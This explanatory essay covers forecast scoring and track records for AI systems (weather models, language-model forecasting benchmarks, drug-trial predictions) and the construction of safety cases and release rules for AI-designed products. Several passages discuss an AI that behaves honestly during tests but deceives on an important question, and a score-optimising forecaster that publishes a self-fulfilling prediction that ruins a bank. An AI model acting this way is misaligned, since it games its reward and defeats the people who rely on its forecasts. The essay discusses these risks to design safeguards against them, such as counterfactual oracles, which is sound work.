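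Statisticians can split the Brier score into a fixed term for the uncertainty of the outcomes, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. *Miscalibration* is the average squared difference between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. *Discrimination* is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall rate. If 30 of 100 drugs succeed, the fixed term is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

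| Forecaster | Forecasts | Drugs that succeeded | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for all 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% for 20, 15% for 80 | 18 of the 20, 12 of the 80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Clara | 60% for 30, 40% for 70 | All 30, none of the 70 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Ben has the best score, but Clara's forecasts contain the most information. Once the company notices that her 60% always means success and her 40% always means failure, it can correct her forecasts and choose perfectly. It can't improve Anna's forecasts this way, because she gives every drug the same one.

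### How slowly a record builds up for rare events

Suppose an event has a 1% chance each time. One forecaster always says 1%, and an overconfident one always says 0.1%. When the event happens, the odds that the first is the better forecaster rise tenfold. When it doesn't, they fall by about 0.9%, because the overconfident forecaster gave that outcome a slightly higher probability. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is

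0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 from even odds takes about 210 forecasts on average. By the same calculation, distinguishing someone who correctly says 70% from someone who says 50% takes only about 36 forecasts.

Luck matters a great deal with so few events. The event has a 12% chance of not happening even once in 210 forecasts, and the odds would then favour the overconfident forecaster by about 7 to 1. For a one-in-a-million event, it takes about 2.1 million forecasts to distinguish the right forecast from one that is ten times too low.

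### Weather forecasts and unprecedented heat

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. Meteorologists can check the models' forecasts every day at thousands of places, so the models have a far larger track record than any AI system that predicts elections or drug trials. They now often beat the best physics-based models on average accuracy. But a warning system has to predict extremes, which are rare in the training data, and some future extremes will exceed anything in it.

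*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model, on temperatures and wind speeds that broke the local record for the month. In 2020, there were 162,751 such heat records, counted by place and time. The AI models mostly did better than HRES across all of that year's weather, but HRES did better on the records. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

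The apparent failure of a good track record as soon as conditions become unfamiliar may reflect how the forecasts were scored. A test that considers only days on which a record fell doesn't count false alarms, so a model that predicted records too often could do well in it. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that HRES tended to win when they scored only observed records, while AI models generally won under scores that also counted false alarms. The differences came mainly from miscalibration, as in Clara's case. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) similarly reports that AI forecasts have more potential accuracy on record-breaking events once both kinds of model have been recalibrated.

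The choice of score doesn't fully explain the results. One of the scores that count false alarms can penalise them three times as heavily as misses, which favours cautious models. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their test on cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better.

A more basic problem is that these AI models gave a single number. Training them to minimise squared error makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, such a model predicts 39 °C. If the old record is 40 °C, the model therefore won't predict a new one, even though the chance of one is 50%.

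Wessel and colleagues instead compared *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Three days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score for record heat in 2022 than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated, while records happened about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which closed part of the gap.

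*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. As the margin over the old record increased, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too rarely. The two studies used different estimates of the actual weather as their main reference, and Van Velthoven and colleagues showed that changing only the reference can reverse a ranking of models.

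These results are good evidence that AI systems can give useful probabilities for record-breaking heat. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of records, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring places, and both ensemble studies cover only 2022. The wind results also show that a system that predicts one kind of extreme well may not predict another well.

### Language models on live questions

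Researchers can test a language model's forecasting quickly by asking about events that have already happened. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or a web search may return an article published after the event. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus analyses and outside research, cites a study in which models told to ignore outcomes they had learned had scores that differed by 52% from those of models that hadn't learned them.

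Even a small leak of answers can change the conclusion of a back-test. In one back-test, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system that would otherwise score 0.111 would also reach 0.108 if leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions. According to the review, the developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and a system may use many results for each question.

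ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI points out that models therefore can't have learned the answers in training. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

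This means the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticises the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment also notes that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

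For some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore have outscored most of them by copying the price, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence that it can forecast something nobody has bet on, such as whether a new enzyme will work.

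Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared AI systems with people on 99 questions in early 2026. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. The 2026 comparison is the better evidence of near parity, because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. But nine of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot.

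### Five out of six drug trials

Forecasts of drug trials are closer to the checks that AI-designed products need. In July 2026, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials that had not yet reported results. By October, it had been right about five of six, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. The company simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria, then models the drug's effect on them.

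It correctly predicted that del-desiran, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy, would fail, although Novartis had expected annual sales of up to $5 billion. It also correctly predicted that the heart drug ziltivekimab would fail, that another heart drug, Wainua, would show a weak benefit, and that a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine would succeed. Its mistake was on pelacarsen, the drug that lowered lipoprotein(a) without preventing heart attacks.

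Reuters had the predictions before the results, so leaked answers can't explain this record, but the record is very short. Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the company's accuracy runs from 36% to 99.6%. Someone who predicted failure every time would have got four right, if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure. By the same method as before, it takes about 33 trials on average to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

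The reported predictions were also verdicts rather than probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The company has made predictions for many other trials. To judge its record fairly, readers need the results of all its predictions, or of a set that someone outside the company chose in advance.

The algorithm's next forecasts will add some evidence. It predicts that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in two Phase 3 lupus trials and that zasocitinib, the psoriasis drug, will fail in Phase 2 studies of two bowel diseases. A Biogen executive objected that regulators have only ever approved two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past trials may tend to predict failure. She has an obvious interest in the drug, but if nearly all lupus drugs fail, correctly predicting another failure would show little skill.

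### From past accuracy to future trust

Suppose an AI system has made 10,000 well-calibrated forecasts, and it now gives a 0.1% chance that a microbe released into the sea will spread beyond the test area. The case for relying on this forecast assumes that:

- the new question resembles the old ones;
- the outcomes that people could check were typical of all the outcomes;
- the forecasts didn't change what happened;
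- the system answers important questions in the same way as unimportant ones.

Tomorrow's temperature in London easily meets the first condition, record heat meets it less well, and the microbe may not meet it at all. If the 10,000 forecasts were about share prices and elections, they are weak evidence of how well the system predicts marine biology. Even if a few were about biology, the system could have been overconfident on those while being calibrated on average, and there would be too few cases for anyone to notice.

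The second condition fails when people act on the forecasts. If a drug company runs only the trials that an AI system gives a high chance of success, the system could give 100 drugs a 10% chance each when 40 of them would have worked, and its record would look no worse. An executive at QuantHealth, another simulation company, told Reuters that it may soon be unethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. That is a reasonable concern, but a company that stops every such trial can't check the forecasts behind those decisions. It could still run a few, chosen at random from those with some chance of helping patients.

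Long-term forecasts have a similar problem, because the short-term ones resolve first and an early record contains nothing about delayed harms.

The last condition is the hardest to test, since an AI system may behave well only during tests. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it may hide its aims until it can achieve them. An honest system and one that waits for an important question before deceiving would produce the same 10,000 forecasts. The record is equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

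Proper scoring rules don't remove this danger, because they reward honesty only in forecasters that aim for a good score. One lie can worsen the Brier score for that forecast by at most 1, and the average over 10,000 forecasts by at most 0.0001. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes that every case has the same chance of failure. People can mix important questions with ordinary ones to hide from the system which answers they will act on, but some questions, such as one about releasing a microbe into the sea, are hard to disguise.

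### Forecasts that change the outcome

The third condition usually holds for weather forecasts, because they don't change the weather, but it often fails for forecasts about people. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast makes customers withdraw their money and raises the chance to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would then both be perfectly calibrated.

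The Brier score favours the worse of the two. Announcing 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, while announcing 95% gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. An AI system that optimises its score and accounts for its own influence would therefore announce 95% and help cause the bank to fail. The proof that honesty gives the best score assumes that *p* does not depend on the forecast.

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of spreading, but a forecast of 50% or more makes people take precautions that reduce the chance to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

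Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove the incentive. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. A random device decides whether anyone may read each answer. In a small share of cases, say 1%, the answer stays hidden until the outcome is known, and a program then scores it. In the other 99%, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no score.

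The oracle can therefore improve its score only by predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. For the bank, that prediction is 20%, and announcing 95% would only lower its score. For the epidemic, it is 80%. That forecast will probably turn out wrong once people read it and take precautions, but it gives them the warning they need.

This safeguard makes the record slower to build. If only 1% of answers are scored, collecting 210 scored forecasts takes about 21,000 questions, and people have to accept missing any warnings in the hidden answers. If they ask several copies of the oracle, they have to hide all the answers at once, because otherwise one copy's published answer could affect the outcome used to score another. The method also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question, so it gives no protection against a system with other goals.

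### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues want to train a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world and give honest probabilities without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions.

The system would average over all plausible theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a certain action has a 40% chance of causing harm according to one and no chance according to the other. A system that chose the second would classify the action as safe, while averaging the two with equal weight gives a 20% chance of harm. The weights aren't always equal, since simpler theories start with a higher probability. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the 2025 proposal suggests asking for predictions about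 an imagined world in which the AI system doesn't exist or has no influence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Its predictor learns from data that separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that a drug is safe, the data record only that they wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. This should keep the predictor from simply repeating what people say or picking up their goals.

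They also require that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its published answers. The predictor can calculate what would happen after each possible announcement about the bank, but it gets no reward for choosing one. If several announcements would be accurate, a separate program chooses among them using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one.

This requirement limits how developers can use a track record. If they keep the version of the predictor that scores best in real use, they may select the one whose 95% forecast ruined the bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out choosing between versions based on their errors after release. People could still use the record to decide whether to rely on the predictor, as long as that decision doesn't affect which version developers train or keep.

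Their main safety result is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*chance of a dangerous predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number for a real system.

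Much of the design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no complete method for doing it. Exact averaging over theories is impossible in practice, and according to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the approximate methods only on small, specialised problems. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover misuse, such as turning the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it.

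Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks an action if the predicted chance of serious harm is too high. For the worst harms, the acceptable chance might be one in a million. A guardrail could underestimate a chance that small tenfold and still have an excellent record on everyday questions. People would need about two million comparable cases to notice the error from outcomes alone.

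## Building a safety case from experimental evidence

Before a company sells an AI-designed product, someone has to combine the proofs, test results and forecasts into one judgement of whether it is safe enough. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

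A safety case starts with a *claim* about what will not happen and a *context of use*, meaning who will use the product, how and for how long. The *evidence* can include proofs, experiments and experience with similar products, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim in that context. If a company moves an enzyme from a liquid detergent to a powder, people may inhale it, so the old skin tests no longer support the claim even though their results are still correct.

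### Two cases side by side

Suppose an AI system writes the dosing routine for an insulin pump, along with a proof that the routine never sends more than ten dose commands an hour. Another AI system designs an enzyme that removes grease stains, and a company wants to add it to a liquid laundry detergent.

| | Dosing routine | Detergent enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The routine will not give any user an overdose | No more than 1 user in 10,000 a year will have a serious reaction |
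| Context of use | Adults, one pump model, one strength of insulin | Household washing, up to a stated concentration |
| Main evidence | A proof certificate | A one-year trial with 30,000 users |

Each argument has several steps, and the claim is in doubt if any of them is wrong. The percentages in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.

**Dosing routine**

| Step | Evidence | Possible error | Relies on | Chance of error (illustrative) |
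|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten commands an hour is a safe limit | Medical and engineering review | Some users need a lower limit | The reviewers | 0.1% |
| The routine keeps to the limit | Proof certificate | The proof checker has a bug | The checker's programmers | 0.0001% |
| The pump behaves as the world model assumes | Tests of the processor and clock | The clock resets when the battery is low | The hardware engineers | 0.1% |
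| Every pump contains the proven routine | Check of the installed software | The factory installs an old version | The manufacturer | 0.01% |

**Detergent enzyme**

| Step | Evidence | Possible error | Relies on | Chance of error (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product matches the tested sample | Chemical analysis of factory batches | An impurity that nobody looked for | The factory and its chemists | 1% |
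| The enzyme is not poisonous | Tests on cells and animals | It harms only people | The testing laboratory | 1% |
| Serious reactions are rare | No serious reaction in the trial | The trial was lucky | The trial's doctors | 1% |
| Customers resemble the trial's participants | Survey of customers | More customers have eczema or wash by hand | The trial's designers | 2% |
| No harm appears later | Experience with similar enzymes | Allergies develop after years of use | The experts who judged the similarity | 1% |

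Neither case relies on the AI system, as long as people independent of it control the specification, the tests and the measurements.

The 1% for the trial is the chance that the claim is wrong despite a clean result, which depends partly on the base rate. By the rule of three, a year without a serious reaction among 30,000 users rules out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose one in six enzymes that reach such a trial exceeds this limit, and the others cause hardly any reactions. An enzyme over the limit has at most a 5% chance of a clean trial, so a clean trial lowers the probability that it exceeds the limit from 17% to about 1%.

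### How doubts combine

The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 6% for the enzyme and about 0.21% for the routine. If the errors are independent, the enzyme's figure is 5.9%. If they tend to occur together, it could be as low as 2%, the largest chance of error in any single step. The sum is the safest figure to use because the true chance cannot exceed it, however the errors are related.

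Small chances of error at each step add up over a long argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a calculation that put the risk of a particle accelerator in New York State turning the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter, at less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

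Repeating a test removes little doubt if every run shares a flaw, as with the contaminated enzyme samples. Suppose three laboratories test whether the enzyme is poisonous, all using the same purified sample. In 9% of harmful products, the harm comes from an impurity that purification removes, so all three tests miss it. Each test also misses 1% of the other harmful products at random.

A harmful product then passes one test 9.9% of the time and all three 9.0% of the time. If harmless products always pass, one pass multiplies the odds that the product is harmless by about 10, and three passes multiply them by about 11. Passing three independent tests with the same 9.9% error rate would multiply them by about 1,000. The company would learn much more by testing the detergent as it leaves the factory. If this fourth test misses only 1% of harmful products, including those with an impurity, passing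 all four tests multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report that gives a disaster a one-in-a-billion chance really gives the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. *P*(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Ord and colleagues use a standard formula to include the chance that the argument is wrong:

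*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. According to a statistical model they cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

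Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software produced numbers in imperial units that another treated as metric.

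For the two safety cases, let *X* mean that the claim is false. If the rest of the argument is sound, the remaining risk is that the main evidence is misleading because of a bug in the proof checker or a lucky trial. The other steps determine the chance that the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, an old version of the routine may also be safe.

| | Dosing routine | Detergent enzyme |
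|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.21% | 5% |
| Risk if it is flawed | 5% | 20% |
| Total risk | about 0.011% | about 2% |

Accounting for flaws in the argument doubles the enzyme's risk but multiplies the routine's by about 100. The routine is still much less likely to fail, but a perfect proof checker would lower its risk by only about 1%. To make the routine safer, the company should review the specification and test the clock.

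The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. One physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroys the Earth at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a low figure isn't robust, because the estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

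If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the argument could mean that the risk is lower, but almost any other value would be higher. An independent second argument can greatly reduce this doubt, though not eliminate it. For the collider, physicists first argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that, even if the black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays hitting dense stars would produce the same kinds naturally, and the dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

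The detergent company could similarly measure how much enzyme stays on washed clothes. If the amount is far too small to cause a reaction, people who wear the clothes are safe even if the trial was misleading. Suppose this second argument fails in one in ten of the cases where the first is flawed. The chance that both fail is then 0.5%, and the total risk falls from about 2% to 1.1%. But the measurement doesn't cover people who wash by hand and touch the detergent itself, so the company would have to exclude that use or test it separately.

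### Combining proofs, experiments and monitors

The proof about the dosing routine guarantees that the pump delivers at most 15 units an hour only if each command delivers at most 1.5 units. A safety case can list every such assumption, with an experiment that tests it before release and a monitor that checks it during use.

| Assumption in the proof | Experiment before release | Monitor during use |
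|---|---|---|
| Each command delivers at most 1.5 units | Measurements with new and worn motors | A flow sensor |
| The clock runs at the right speed | Tests with heat, cold and a low battery | A second clock |
| The software is unchanged | Inspection of finished pumps | A check each time the pump starts |

Suppose the motor has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit at some point despite passing the tests, and the flow sensor misses 2% of such faults. The chance of an undetected fault is then 0.02%. But if moisture causes one in ten motor faults and also disables the sensor, the chance rises to about 0.12%. Engineers therefore have to test the sensor too, by deliberately causing faults, including ones that might affect the motor and sensor together.

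The monitor must also trigger a safe response. Stopping the pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. So the pump must sound an alarm, and the safety case needs evidence that users hear it and have another way to inject insulin. For an enzyme in a detergent, the monitor might be a system for reporting skin reactions, and the response might be a recall.

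### A rule for release

No safety case reduces the risk to zero, so people need a rule for deciding when to stop testing. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, allowing for flaws in the argument, and *H* the harm this would cause if nobody intervened. Let *s* be the share of that harm that people could neither prevent nor repair after release. This share is close to 0 for a product that is easy to recall and 1 for something irreversible. The expected harm from release is *psH*.

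A further test that catches a share *d* of failures prevents *dpsH* of harm on average. Let *W* be the cost of waiting for it, including the price of the test and the benefits people miss in the meantime, and let *B* be the total benefit of release. With harms, costs and benefits in the same units, people should release the artifact if

*psH* < *B*, and *dpsH* < *W* for every available test.

Under this rule, the benefit must exceed the expected harm, and no further test should prevent more harm than it costs. If only the second condition fails, people should test further before releasing the artifact. If the first fails, they should withhold it unless further tests could lower *p* enough. The rule ignores the chance that a test wrongly rejects a good artifact, which makes testing somewhat less attractive.

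Suppose an AI system designs a harmless floor tile from ordinary ingredients, and there is a 5% chance that it cracks within a few years. The damage would cost $2 million if nobody noticed, but the company would notice after a quarter of it, or $500,000, so the expected harm is $25,000. A test that catches 80% of such failures would prevent $20,000 of damage on average. If the test and the delay cost $100,000, the company should sell the tiles without testing them and replace any that crack.

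Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of a hidden side effect that would seriously harm 5,000 people, or 1,000 if doctors notice it and stop. If they would notice it, the expected harm is 100 people, and a two-year trial that detects 70% of such side effects would spare 70 of them. If the drug treats mild headaches, the trial is worth the wait. If it treats a fatal disease and would save an average of 100 lives a year, even allowing for the chance that it doesn't work, a two-year delay would lose an expected 200 lives, so the rule favours giving it to those patients now. However, patients who can already get the drug may not volunteer for a trial with a placebo, so early release can also prevent doctors from learning whether it works.

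**A self-spreading organism.** For a microbe that eats plastic in the sea, *s* is close to 1 even with staged exposure, because nobody could recall it. If it could harm 10 million people, and society accepts an expected harm of at most ten people, the chance of disaster must be below one in a million. If the safety argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, as in the enzyme's case, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1 in 50,000. Such a figure would be hard to support with evidence for a new organism. Most of the plastic will still be there next year, so waiting, or using the enzyme in a closed tank, makes more sense.

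Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. Some people want more caution about catastrophes than expected harm implies, which would make the limit stricter.

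Ord and colleagues argue that such reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems to them just as likely to do so. By contrast, a microbe that reproduces in the sea could plausibly cause widespread harm.

The rule doesn't forbid every self-spreading organism. Some researchers want to release mosquitoes whose altered genes would spread through wild populations and reduce malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Many people could die while the decision is delayed, and that decision depends on rough estimates of what could go wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with such estimates whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

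### What the FDA proposes

The closest official counterpart to such a safety case is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies on AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company defines the question, the model's context of use and the risk. It then plans and carries out an assessment, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

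The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence is high and a wrong decision would be serious, so the model is high-risk. In the other example, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium.

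If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use. These options correspond to lowering *p* or *s* in the release rule. The draft also recommends monitoring a model that stays in use, because its performance can change when new data differ from the training data.

Unlike the release rule, the draft sets no numerical limit and doesn't include what is lost by waiting in its risk rating. The FDA does, however, weigh benefits against risks when assessing a drug. Rough categories are easier to apply when nobody can defend an exact probability, but they can't show whether another year of testing is worthwhile.

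The draft excludes drug discovery. If a company uses one AI system to design a molecule and another to decide which trial participants can go home, the guidance applies only to the second. This makes sense if the molecule has to pass the same laboratory tests and trials as any other, because those tests don't depend on how it was designed. If the design system's predictions replaced some of the tests, the draft would cover that use, because the predictions would then be evidence about safety.

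Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, reports that the corresponding European framework does include discovery, and that the American document was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also called it a draft in mid-2026. Even a final version would not be legally binding.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles, including a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. The principles fill two pages, and a former FDA scientist quoted in BioSpace's *3 Top Challenges Facing Regulatory Professionals Right Now* says they lack depth. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, writes that the pace of further work is uncertain because the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have left.

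The FDA has been stricter about AI in drug manufacturing. It told one manufacturer that an authorised person must review and clear any output from an AI agent, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). It is unclear how thorough that review has to be. A safety case that relies on the review needs evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes. The company can measure this by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find.
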